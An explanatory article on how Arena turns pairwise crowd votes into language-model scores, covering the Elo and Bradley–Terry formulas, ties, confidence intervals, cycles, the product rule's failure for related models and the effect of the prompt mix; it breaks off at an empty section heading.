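# Hidden assumptions in Elo-style rankings of language models from crowd votes

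## How do crowd votes become a model's score?

Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A person types a request, called a prompt, and the model writes an answer. In one popular way of ranking models, people read two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. A formula then turns the votes into a single number per model. Many readers call this number an "Elo score", after the chess ratings that the method comes from. Sorting models by this number ranks them from best to worst only if several assumptions about the models, the voters and the prompts are true.

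The best-known ranking of this kind is Arena, a free website at arena.ai. Students at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It began inside LMSYS, a research group that grew out of a collaboration of five universities, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). It moved to its own site, LMArena, in September 2024, became a company in spring 2025 and took the name Arena in January 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that it has sold detailed evaluations to businesses and AI developers since September 2025. The labs whose models it ranks are therefore also its customers. Its chief executive, Angelopoulos, wrote in *$100M in eight months* that by June 2026 its annualized revenue had passed $100 million and visitors had cast more than 82 million votes. Investors valued it at $3.1 billion that October,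 according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The scores matter because developers cite their models' positions and companies look to such rankings when choosing between competing products.

### From a prompt to a vote

Suppose a visitor asks for a three-day itinerary in Lisbon. Arena sends the prompt to two models and shows their answers side by side, labelled only Model A and Model B. The visitor can keep chatting with both before choosing a winner, declaring a tie or rejecting both answers as bad. Arena reveals the models' names only after the vote. Each such comparison is called a battle. Arena chooses which models compete, and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes that Arena changes the odds of drawing each model as new ones arrive and old ones retire.

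*Chatbot Arena*, the founders' paper (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), justifies this design by arguing that it is hard to hold a large crowd to one grading scale, whereas anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. The site offers no ready-made prompts because the founders wanted varied questions that resemble real use.

According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes don't affect the ranking if they are cast after the models' names appear or in the side-by-side mode, where visitors pick two models by name. In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly drawn models, and according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, votes from those battles have counted since 12 May. These battles start in the middle of a conversation and tend to involve longer queries, harder prompts and coding. Visitors can skip the vote, and Arena drops the skips, so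 every remaining vote names a winner.

Arena discards some votes before it computes scores. An earlier edition of the same log, LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, describes two filters that the company tightened in July 2025. The first keeps only a limited number of copies of frequently repeated prompts, which removes around 10% of all votes. The second uses a language model to detect users who try to identify the competing models, for example by asking "What is your name?", and it flags less than 4%. In September 2025, Arena added a filter for voters whose choices look arbitrary.

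Under Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model joins the leaderboard once its score has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes and typically more. The public must normally also have access to the model, by download, through a programming interface or through a service such as the ChatGPT app. In private testing, developers can have unreleased models judged under codenames and see the results privately, but at least one of the two models in every battle is public.

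Arena now runs separate leaderboards for text, images, video, web development and more. Its leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools, also uses signals such as file downloads and retries. The text leaderboard, the oldest, is still based on votes.

### The chess formula

Arena began with the system that Arpad Elo devised for chess. The launch post, by Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, presented a first table of Elo ratings from about a week of votes. In this system every player has a rating, and the gap between two ratings gives the expected score of the first player, A, against the second, B:

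E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is A's rating minus B's. If there are no ties, E is simply A's chance of winning. After the game, A's rating changes:

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

S is the result: 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. The constant K sets the size of the steps. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024) reprints the Arena code, which uses K = 4.

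If A is rated 1500 and B is rated 1450, the gap is 50, so E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.125)) = 0.571. If A wins, it gains 4 × (1 − 0.571) = 1.7 points and rises to 1501.7, while B drops to 1448.3. If B wins, A loses 4 × 0.571 = 2.3 points. A tie lowers A's rating by 0.3 points, because a tie counts as 0.5, which is less than the expected 0.571.

The update uses only the current ratings and the latest result. The influence of old results therefore fades, and the same results in a different order give different ratings. If two evenly matched models meet only each other and K = 4, each new battle shrinks the influence of all earlier ones by a little over 1%, so a vote loses half its weight after about 60 more battles. A larger K makes old results fade faster and the ratings fluctuate more. As long as K stays fixed, the ratings never settle completely, however many votes come in.

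### Why Arena gave up Elo

Elo gives more weight to recent games. This suits chess, where players improve and decline, but it was a problem for Arena. LMSYS's December 2023 announcement, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), reported that the ratings varied considerably. LMSYS had looked for a value of K that would keep them stable while letting strong new models rise quickly. It eventually shuffled the record of battles into 1,000 random orders and computed Elo scores for each. This stabilized the scores, but the confidence intervals from the same shuffling were too wide.

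The team also pointed to two differences between Arena and chess. Chess games are played all over the world, so it helps to have a formula that needs only the two players' current ratings, whereas Arena has every battle in one database and can use them all at once. Also, most language models do not change, because their weights, the numbers that determine their answers, are fixed. LMSYS acknowledged that a company hosting its own model can alter it without notice, and said it tried to use specific dated versions where it could. With the switch it also stopped pooling two versions of GPT-4, which then scored 49 points apart, at 1201 and 1152.

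If the models' strengths are fixed, the order of the battles carries no information, so it makes sense to fit all the votes together with the Bradley–Terry model, a close relative of Elo. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil) treats Bradley–Terry as the batch form, which processes all the games at once, and Elo as the online form, which processes them one at a time. When LMSYS switched from Elo to Bradley–Terry, it found nearly the same ranking by both methods, but Bradley–Terry was more stable and gave better confidence intervals. The old name remained in use, and the table in the post announcing the switch still has a column headed "Arena Elo Rating".

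### Fitting one strength per model

The Bradley–Terry model dates from 1952. It gives each competitor one fixed strength, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their strengths, a and b:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

Equivalently, the log-odds of winning equal a − b. The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing.

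Nobody can observe a strength directly. Arena looks for the set of strengths under which the recorded votes are as probable as possible, a method called maximum likelihood. Any candidate set of strengths gives a probability p that A wins a particular battle. Write y = 1 if A did win and y = 0 if B did. The log-likelihood of the candidate set is then

log L = sum over all battles of [ y × log p + (1 − y) × log(1 − p) ]

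A confident prediction lowers this total a lot if it is wrong and barely at all if it is right. The computer adjusts all the strengths together until no further change raises the total. At that point, the number of wins that the fitted strengths predict for each model across its actual battles equals the number it won.

The strengths come out as small decimals. Multiplying them by 400/ln 10, or about 173.7, and adding a constant gives the Arena scores, which are on a scale like that of chess ratings. The constant is 1500 in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) and 1000 in the Arena code that bryanyzhu reprints. The choice doesn't affect predictions, because the formula uses only the differences between models. A gap of 400 points means ten-to-one odds.

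Suppose models A and B meet 100 times and A wins 60. If their scores are equal, the log-likelihood of that record is −69.3. If A's score is 147 points higher, which gives A a 70% chance of winning each vote, the log-likelihood is −69.6. The maximum is −67.3, at the gap where A's predicted chance is exactly 60%. With only two models, this gap can be calculated directly from A's odds of winning, which are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the gap is 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points.

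With more than two models, battles between one pair also affect the predictions for other pairs. If A wins 60 of 100 battles against B, and B wins 60 of 100 against C, the two score gaps add up to 141 points. A's predicted chance of beating C is then 69%, even if there have been no battles between them.

This is how gaps translate into win rates, with no further adjustments to the fit:

| Gap in Arena score | Odds for the higher-scoring model | Its expected win rate |
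|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1.03 to 1 | 50.7% |
| 20 points | 1.12 to 1 | 52.9% |
| 50 points | 1.33 to 1 | 57.1% |
| 100 points | 1.78 to 1 | 64.0% |
| 400 points | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |

When two models' scores are close, each additional point of difference raises the higher-scoring model's expected win rate by about a seventh of a percentage point. In the December 2023 table, GPT-4-Turbo led with 1217, 64 points ahead of the next model, which implies a 59% win rate against that model. The lowest of the table's sixteen models, PPLX-7B-Online, had 1016, and the formula still gives it a win in nearly one out of four battles against GPT-4-Turbo.

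Because the log-odds are a sum, Arena can add terms to the fit. In battles that grow out of one-model chats, it found that people favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if it came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias and estimates its size along with the models' strengths, so that the bias does not end up in the scores. Style control works the same way, with terms for answer length and formatting.

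### Ties and uneven pairings

The basic formula allows only two outcomes, but Arena's voters choose from four options. LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss, which sets y to 0.5 in the log-likelihood, and treated "both are bad" as a tie too. A "win rate" in the table above is therefore wins plus half the ties, as a share of all battles. A model gets the same 70-point lead over a rival with 60 wins and 40 losses, with 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties, or with 20 wins, 80 ties and no losses. A tie between two excellent answers affects the scores in the same way as a vote that both answers are bad.

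Some pairs also meet far more often than others, and this was partly deliberate. A battle between a very strong and a very weak model adds little information, so Chiang and colleagues designed a rule that favours pairs where one more vote would reduce uncertainty the most. In a simulation based on 213,576 real votes, the rule needed 4,400 battles to estimate the win rates of individual pairs to a set precision, while random selection needed 6,800. For the scores themselves the difference was small, 16,400 battles against 17,200. Arena now typically gives each public model the same chance of selection, with adjustments for the leaderboard's integrity and users' experience. Imbalances still arise because new models have had less time to collect votes and retired ones can collect no more.

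If the Bradley–Terry model described voters perfectly, any mix of pairings that connects all the language models would lead to the same strengths, given enough votes. When it is only approximately right, the best-fitting strengths depend most on the pairs with the most battles. To prevent that, Chiang and colleagues divide each battle's contribution to the fit by the probability of drawing that pair. If A has met B 1,000 times and C only 100 times, each battle against C counts ten times as much as each battle against B, so the two pairings carry equal weight overall. The weighted fit estimates the scores that would result if every pair met equally often.

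Arena still reweights votes, and according to its policy, the scores remain unbiased however it sets the sampling. Reweighting makes the scores noisier, though, because a few heavily weighted votes can move a score further. When Arena introduced an improved weighting scheme in July 2025, the confidence intervals widened and more models were tied.

### What the confidence interval covers

Arena reports a confidence interval with each score, and the worked example in LMArena's published ranking code uses a 95% level. If the same crowd repeatedly sent the same kinds of prompts to the same models and cast a new batch of votes each time, the scores would vary by chance. About 95% of the intervals computed from those batches would contain the score that an unlimited supply of such votes would give.

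The width of the interval depends mostly on the number of votes, and halving it takes four times as many. For the pair with 60 wins in 100 battles, the interval around the 70-point gap runs from about 1 to 140 points, so a hundred votes are barely enough to establish which model is ahead. With the same win rate, the gap is 70 plus or minus 22 points after 1,000 battles, and plus or minus 7 after 10,000.

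For a long time Arena found its intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing a new set of battles at random from the recorded ones, with repeats allowed, refitting the scores, and doing this many times to see how much they vary. In July 2025 it switched to a direct formula, which gave nearly the same intervals with a fraction of the computing. Chiang and colleagues had already favoured a formula of this type, the "sandwich" estimate, which remains valid in large samples even if voters do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. In that case, though, the interval surrounds the best-fitting score, and a best fit can still predict particular pairs badly. Their test of the intervals does not show how large that problem is, because it used artificial votes generated from a Bradley–Terry model. On those votes, the intervals contained the true strengths about as often as they should.

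The interval covers only random variation among votes like the ones Arena collected, so it also doesn't account for a different crowd or a different set of questions. If the collected votes are biased, adding more like them narrows the interval around a score with the same bias.

The last step turns scores into ranks. Since November 2025, Arena has published a raw rank, which is the order of the scores, and a rank spread, which is based on the intervals around them. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. Suppose X has an interval of 1490 to 1510, Y of 1480 to 1500 and Z of 1450 to 1470. Y then has a raw rank of 2 and a spread of 1 to 2, because it could be level with X or ahead of it. Z's best and worst possible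 ranks are both 3.

### The assumptions

To read an Arena score as a measure of how good a model is, one has to accept the following:

- **One strength per model.** A single number fits a model's battles against every opponent, so the gap between two scores gives the right odds for any pair.
- **Comparable prompts and voters for every pair.** A's battles against B involve much the same questions and people as A's battles against C. Otherwise the gaps reflect who asked what, as well as how strong the models are.
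- **No change over time.** Models, voters and prompts stay the same while the votes accumulate, so that an old vote and a new one are evidence about the same thing. Statisticians call this stationarity.
- **Honest and blind votes.** Voters do not know which model wrote which answer, and they press the button that matches their opinion.
- **A vote that tracks quality.** The answer that people prefer is, on the whole, the better answer.

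## Can one number per model describe who beats whom?

Assuming that each model has a single strength involves three increasingly strict claims, and the votes can support one while contradicting another.

The weakest claim is that there is an overall winner, which voting theorists call a Condorcet winner: a model that wins more than half of its battles against each of the others. Transitivity is the stronger claim that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. When it holds, the models can be listed in an order where each usually beats all those below it. An overall winner can exist without transitivity, for example if model W beats every other model while X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X.

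The product rule is stricter than transitivity because it also determines how often A beats C. The odds of A beating C must equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C. In the earlier example, A won 60% of its battles against B, and B won 60% of its battles against C. Each result gives odds of 1.5, and 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so A must beat C in 2.25/3.25 = 69.2% of their battles. Transitivity alone requires only that A win more than 50% of them.

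If voters choose A over C 80% of the time, the order A, B, C is still right, but no three scores can match all three win rates. With equally many battles for each pair, the Bradley–Terry fit is a compromise, predicting that A beats B 64% of the time, B beats C 64%, and A beats C 76%.

### How consistent voters can produce a cycle

Suppose three voters each have a fixed ranking of three models and always vote accordingly:

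| | Favourite | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. Voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so B beats C and C beats A by the same margin. The majority preferences form a cycle, although each voter is consistent. Bradley–Terry gives all three models the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, but the winner of each pair actually gets 67% of the votes.

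Different prompts can have this effect even with a single voter. If the three rows were one person's rankings for coding, translation and poetry, with equally many prompts of each kind, the totals would be the same. A cycle in the vote data can therefore arise even when people vote carefully, because the better model may depend on who is asking and what they ask for.

### Cycles in real votes

In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026) looked for such patterns in seven sets of human votes, five of them from Arena. The models wrote text, answered questions about pictures, searched the web or generated images and video. The researchers' method for finding the best model cheaply works only if there is an overall winner. All seven datasets had an overall winner, but transitivity failed in four of them.

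One of the cycles involves models that can read images. Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp beat all three. In another dataset, three image generators formed a cycle with win rates of 52%, 52% and 51%.

Margins that thin could easily be chance. Distinguishing 51% from 50% with 95% confidence takes nearly 10,000 votes on a single pair. For three of the datasets, Gharat and colleagues required only that each pair of models had been compared at least once. Four failures out of seven may therefore overstate the problem. The evidence for an overall winner can be much stronger. In the dataset with the 51% win, the top image generator took at least 60% of the votes against every rival.

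In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) applied a standard consistency test to a larger dataset of 244,978 Arena battles between 57 models and found no statistically significant inconsistencies.

### Testing the product rule

The product rule can fail even if there is no cycle of winners, so it needs a separate test. Taking logarithms turns its multiplication into addition, so if the rule holds, the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A must add up to zero. In the example with wins of 60%, 60% and 80%, the sum is 0.41 + 0.41 − 1.39 = −0.57, so the rule fails.

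*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) measured how far such loops depart from zero in Arena votes. Xing removed ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes from 57,477 battles, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. A "cyclic" component, which no set of scores could reproduce, made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, measured by their squares.

Some cyclic variation appears by chance even if the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. To estimate how much, Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from a fitted Bradley–Terry model. The average cyclic share was 2.5%, and fewer than one simulation in a hundred reached the observed 4.2%.

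The departure is statistically significant by this test, but small. After a correction for noise, using one score per model loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, compared with one bit in a fair coin toss. The result also depends on how ties are treated. When Xing counted each tie as half a win, the probability of seeing so large a departure by chance rose from 0.8% to 6%. Xing also warns that pooling votes across many people and prompts can create loops by itself, and that Arena chose which models to compare.

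Xing's own explanation is that voters have limited attention. Some differences between answers are obvious, while others, such as a subtle factual error, take effort to find. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a vote equal the true difference in quality times an attention multiplier, plus a term for habits such as favouring the answer on one side. If the multiplier varies between pairs, the log-odds around a loop generally no longer add up to zero.

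A Bradley–Terry fit can rank a model below one that it usually beats. In an example based on Xing's, A wins 60% of its battles against B and 60% against C, while B wins 88% against C. Although A usually beats both other models, the fit puts B about 21 points ahead of A if all pairs meet equally often. The fitted order then follows each model's average win rate, as in a Borda count, and B averages 64% to A's 60%.

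In real votes, one model can beat another head-to-head without having a higher average win rate. Gharat and colleagues found this in six of their seven datasets. Among five text models, for example, DeepSeek R1 beat DeepSeek V3, but its average win rate across the group was no higher than V3's.

### Where the rule fails: related models

Xing's test detects a departure but doesn't identify which pairs of models cause it. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) suspected that the product rule would fail between closely related models. They tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024.

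Before using any votes, they sorted the pairs of models by relationship. Some pairs were versions of one model, such as the March and June 2023 releases of GPT-4. Others were different sizes from one generation, such as Meta's Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B, which have about 70 billion and 8 billion weights. A larger group shared only a lab, and they counted the rest as unrelated.

The researchers then added a multiplier, k, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

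log-odds that A beats B = k × (a − b)

For unrelated pairs, k is 1. A value above 1 means the votes are more one-sided than the gap in scores implies, which Bakshi and colleagues call greater decisiveness. After excluding ties and pairs with fewer than 50 decisive votes, they estimated k at 1.37 (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76) for versions of one model, 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) for sizes of one model, and 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) for other models from the same lab.

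Because k multiplies log-odds, it changes win rates less than you might expect from its size. When k is 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%.

Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive battles against Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against shared opponents imply a win rate of only 60.3%. These rates correspond to gaps of 105 and 73 Arena points. With that many battles, chance would typically shift the direct win rate by no more than about one percentage point.

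Bakshi and colleagues also tested the product rule without using fitted scores. For each pair of models with at least three opponents in common, they compared the direct log-odds with the log-odds implied by those opponents. The product rule requires a line through the results to have a slope of 1. The slope was 0.99 for pairs of unrelated models, 1.28 for pairs of versions, 1.23 for pairs of sizes and 1.10 for other pairs from the same lab.

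This is good news for most of the leaderboard, since about 89% of the votes compared unrelated models. The rule is still an approximation for those pairs, because individual results varied around the Bradley–Terry predictions more than chance alone would explain.

### Ties, timing and newer models

Ties made up 44% of the votes between versions and 43% of those between sizes, compared with 35% for unrelated pairs, so dropping ties could exaggerate the effect. Arena also shows a new model often in its first weeks, frequently against its predecessor. If the two models' battles with other models took place at different times, changes in the crowd or the models could look like greater decisiveness.

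Bakshi and colleagues repeated the analysis in several ways to test these possibilities:

| Analysis | k for versions | k for sizes | k for one lab's other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result, without ties | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Ties as a separate third outcome | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Ties as half a win, Arena's method | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Separate scores for each week | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
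| Without each model's first four weeks | 1.64 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Prompts reweighted to match unrelated pairs | 1.37 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| Newer models, 2025 votes, without ties | 1.24 | 1.15 | 1.17 |

The timing checks are evidence against launches as the cause. Unrelated models that arrived within two weeks of each other had a k of 0.99, so arriving together does not make votes more decisive.

Ties matter more, because under Arena's own rule the excess over 1 is about half as large or less. The additional ties pull the related models' results towards 50% and hide part of the effect. The lower figures are the relevant ones for anyone reading win rates off Arena's scores. The higher figures describe only the votes in which voters pick a winner.

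The 2025 data came from 135,634 votes on 53 newer models. Together, the three multipliers differed from 1 by more than chance would explain. Individually they were much less certain, and the interval for versions ran from 0.97 to 2.37 with the same 50-vote minimum as before. The newer votes point in the same direction, but there are too few of them to show whether the size of the effect has changed.

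### Why near-copies are easier to separate

Choice theorists expected this pattern long before language models existed. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. The product rule is the two-option counterpart of Luce's axiom.

A year later, the economist Gérard Debreu objected with an example about recordings of music. A listener comparing two recordings of the same piece can concentrate on the few details that differ, so the slightly better one wins often. When the listener compares either recording with something quite different, the choice is a matter of taste and the small difference in quality hardly affects it, so no single score per recording fits both kinds of choice.

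An older theory, published by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927, expresses this in numbers. Each option has an average appeal, but its appeal on any particular occasion varies around that average. For two models with average appeals a and b, the chance that A wins is

P(A beats B) = Φ( (a − b) / (σ√(2(1 − ρ))) )

Here σ is the size of the variation, ρ is the correlation between the two models' variations, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If A and B tend to do well and badly on the same occasions, ρ is high and the shared variation cancels out in the comparison, so a small difference in average appeal decides more of the votes.

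Suppose A's average appeal is higher than B's by half of σ. A wins 64% of the time if the two models' variations are unrelated, and 69% if they have a correlation of 0.47. Bakshi and colleagues calculate that their k of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47 if unrelated models have a correlation of zero. Models from different labs probably share some training data, which would make the true correlation between related models higher.

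Ratings from another project, PRISM, support this account. In PRISM, 1,396 people rated up to four answers to the same prompt. After removing each model's average rating, Bakshi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.14 between unrelated models and 0.50 between versions of the same model, but the second figure is based on only two pairs of versions.

In both the 2024 and the 2025 votes for which the models' answers were available, similarity in wording or formatting predicted decisiveness better than similarity in meaning did. After accounting for similarity in wording, knowing two models' family relationship still improved the prediction in the 2024 data but added almost nothing in the 2025 data.

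Arena's votes cannot be used to test Luce's full axiom, because voters never see more than two answers. Bakshi and colleagues therefore asked four language models to judge sets of two or three answers to 200 Arena prompts. According to Debreu's argument, a near-copy should take votes mainly from the answer it resembles. As predicted, when a near-copy of one answer replaced an unrelated third answer, the odds of the judges choosing the other answer over the original rose by about 10%. But within individual prompts, the average increase was only about 3% and could have been zero. Part of the overall effect may therefore come from related models being strong on the same prompts, and not from judges comparing details more closely.

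The same uncertainty applies to the human votes. Bakshi and colleagues cannot separate what happens within a single vote from differences between voters, such as some voters preferring one lab's style.

Their result also seems to conflict with Xing's theory, which predicts that results will be closer to even when the important difference is hard to notice. If near-copies are hard to tell apart, their battles should look less decisive, but Bakshi and colleagues point out that they look more decisive. Ties may explain part of the conflict. Voters who notice no difference can declare a tie, which they do more often for related models, and the main analysis excludes ties. Near-copies may also differ in ways that are small but easy to see. Neither study measured how attentive Arena's voters were, so the conflict can't be resolved from the votes.

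### Would a different formula help?

One remedy is to add more adjustable numbers to the formula. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, fitted 30 statistical models to about 1.37 million Arena votes. Some let the tendency to tie vary between pairs, and some included correlations between language models, as in Thurstone's theory. The largest had 3,225 adjustable numbers, compared with 129 for plain Bradley–Terry.

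The extra detail greatly improved the fit to the votes already collected. An existing formula with a single setting for ties had a typical error of 103.5 in the number of ties per pair, compared with 15.8 for the largest model. The error fell by a factor of about 6.5, although the paper describes this as an improvement of two orders of magnitude.

On votes not used in the fit, the largest model lost its advantage, with a tie error of 67.1 against 67.4 for the simple formula. A medium-sized version halved the error to 32.3, so modelling ties in more detail helps up to a point. Adding correlations to plain Bradley–Terry made little difference, reducing its error on these votes from 27.4 to 27.1 while slightly worsening another measure of accuracy.

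Ameli and colleagues found that the top-ranked models kept their positions under all the formulas they compared, while lower positions varied more. Bakshi and colleagues tested the version with correlations and found that it predicted results for unfamiliar pairs less well than plain Bradley–Terry. Their own correction, which uses family relationships and needs only six extra numbers, predicted better. But it reduced overall prediction error by only about 0.1%, and nearly all of that came from better predictions of ties.

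Another option is to replace Bradley–Terry with a different rating method. Daynauth and colleagues compared it with Elo, Glicko and a Markov chain method. Glicko, another chess system, adds a measure of how uncertain each rating is. In their Markov chain method, imaginary walkers move between models, usually to the winner of each battle, so the best models collect the most visits.

The researchers first counted how often each method preserved the order of three models when the votes showed one beating the second and the second beating the third. They then fitted each method to three quarters of the votes and predicted the rest. The F1 score in the last column measures how closely the predicted numbers of wins matched the actual ones, with 1 as a perfect match:

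| Method | Orders of three models preserved | F1 score on new Arena votes |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 77.3% | 0.82 |
| Elo | 68.2% | 0.90 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 0.77 |

Bradley–Terry preserved the most orderings, while Elo made the best predictions. Daynauth and colleagues still advise against Elo because its ratings depended heavily on the choice of K and remained unstable even when averaged over more than 1,000 random orders of the battles. They recommend Glicko for large datasets in which some models have far more battles than others, and Bradley–Terry for most other cases.

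Bradley–Terry's weak predictions are surprising because the model is closely related to Elo. The researchers attribute them to lopsided records, such as GPT-4 Turbo's 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses, and compare the problem to the difficulty of predicting rare events. This explanation is not convincing, since nearly 4,000 losses are hardly rare.

On a second dataset of 11 models with nearly equal numbers of battles, all four methods predicted about equally well, with F1 scores of 0.87 or 0.88. The choice of method therefore matters most when battles are unevenly distributed. None of the four solves the problem of related models or cycles, because they all rank models on a single scale.

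### Who needs to worry

The votes clearly violate the product rule. The evidence against transitivity is weaker, since many reported cycles may be due to chance, and every dataset Gharat and colleagues examined had an overall winner.

The failure of the product rule makes little difference to someone who wants to know roughly which models are best. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected the 2023–24 scores for family relationships, scores changed by 2.2 points on average and by no more than 8. No model moved more than three places, and no two versions or sizes of a model swapped order. A different correction, based on the similarity of answers in the 2025 votes, changed scores by up to 21 points. The largest changes were for models whose answers were unlike those of other models.

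The failure matters more to a developer deciding whether to release a new version, or a customer deciding whether a larger model is worth the price. Both are comparing closely related models, and the scores make those matchups look too even. In votes held back from the fit, the predicted log-odds across all related pairs were about 9% too small, which would turn a true win rate of 61% into a predicted 60%. Most of these pairs had only a lab in common. The error can be larger for particular pairs. For the two Llama models, the direct and indirect win rates differ by more than four percentage points.

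Correcting the published scores is harder than finding the error. Bakshi and colleagues learned multipliers from the older votes and applied them to the newer ones, but could not establish that the predicted win rates improved. Direct battles are more reliable. In their simulations, about 260 decisive votes between two related models were enough to estimate the win rate with a typical error of three percentage points. Votes from battles with other opponents left an error of about 2.5 points, however many were collected.

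## How much does the ranking depend on which prompts people send?

Even in direct battles, a model's win rate depends on what people ask. Suppose model X beats model Y on 60% of coding prompts and 45% of all other prompts. If coding makes up a share c of the prompts, X's overall win rate is

0.60 × c + 0.45 × (1 − c)

| Share of coding prompts | X's overall win rate | X's Arena score compared with Y's |
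|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 35 points lower |
| 30% | 49.5% | 3 points lower |
| 40% | 51% | 7 points higher |
| All | 60% | 70 points higher |

X overtakes Y once coding exceeds a third of the prompts, even though neither model has changed. More votes give a more precise win rate for the mix of prompts people happened to send, but they don't settle which model is better. The French government runs a crowd-vote site, and *compar:IA* (2026) names the prompt mix as one reason to treat that site's ranking as indicative.

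Mixing different kinds of prompts can also break the product rule. Suppose half the prompts are about coding and half about writing. In coding, A beats B 90% of the time, while B and C each win half the time against each other. In writing, A and B each win half the time against each other, while B beats C 90% of the time. The rule holds exactly within each half, and A beats C 90% of the time in both. In the combined votes, A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, so the rule predicts that A beats C 84% of the time, but the actual figure is 90%.

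### Rankings on ordinary and expert prompts

In December 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1460 in the general Arena ranking, just behind xAI's Grok 4.1 at 1465. In Arena Expert, a ranking that uses only the most demanding prompts, Opus scored 1545 and Grok 1440, according to LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*.

These gaps imply that Opus wins 49% of battles against Grok on the general mix and 65% on expert prompts. Expert prompts make up 5.5% of the total, so they have little influence on the general score. If the win rates within each group stayed the same, the two models would be level once expert prompts reached about 10% of the total.

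The same analysis covered 139 models. "Thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, typically scored 15 points higher on expert prompts than on general ones, while other models typically scored 9 points lower. There were large exceptions, such as Opus 4.5, which gained 85 points without thinking and 52 with it. The zero point of each scale is arbitrary, so only the differences between these changes are meaningful.

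Arena's mix of prompts reflects who visits the site and what they want. LMArena (2025) released 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025. In the most recent ones, slightly more than half the prompts were in English, and the rest were in more than 100 languages. About a third of the prompts counted as hard. Over the period, the shares of hard prompts and coding rose, while those of mathematics and creative writing fell. A company whose staff mostly write contracts in Portuguese would send very different prompts.

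### How Arena changed its own mix in 2026

Arena can also change the mix of prompts by changing how it collects votes. For example, it inserts battles into one-model chats, and these battles bring in more long, hard, coding and instruction-following prompts, according to the LMArena changelog. When Arena began counting these votes in May 2026, it planned to add those collected since March over the following month and warned that some scores would shift slightly.

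Suppose coding makes up 30% of the prompts in ordinary battles and 50% in the new ones. Once the new battles supply a fifth of the votes, coding's overall share rises to 34%, which is enough for X to overtake Y in the earlier example.

Arena did correct for the two biases in these battles, towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the earlier turns. It added the correction terms, named "is_direct_battle" and "same_org_indicator", to the fits for its text, vision, search and document rankings. In simplified form, with A on the left, the formula becomes

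log-odds that A beats B = a − b + p × D + s × S

D is 1 for a battle that began in a one-model chat and 0 for any other. S is 1 if only A comes from the company whose model wrote the earlier turns, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. The two biases have sizes p and s. If s were 0.1, for example, the same-company advantage would be worth 17 Arena points in each battle where it applied.

Signs of the second bias had appeared a year earlier. Since May 2025, visitors have been able to continue a conversation after voting. Arena then draws two new models and gives both the winning answer as context. LMArena found that Google's Gemini models did worse in these later rounds than in first rounds. The performance of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash fell much less when the previous answer came from another Gemini model. Results for OpenAI's models were mixed.

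If the advantage differs between companies, a single value of s corrects too little for some and too much for others. Neither term restores the old prompt mix, so a model that is good at coding still benefits from the extra coding battles, and the fit counts that benefit as strength.

### Does each language need its own ranking?

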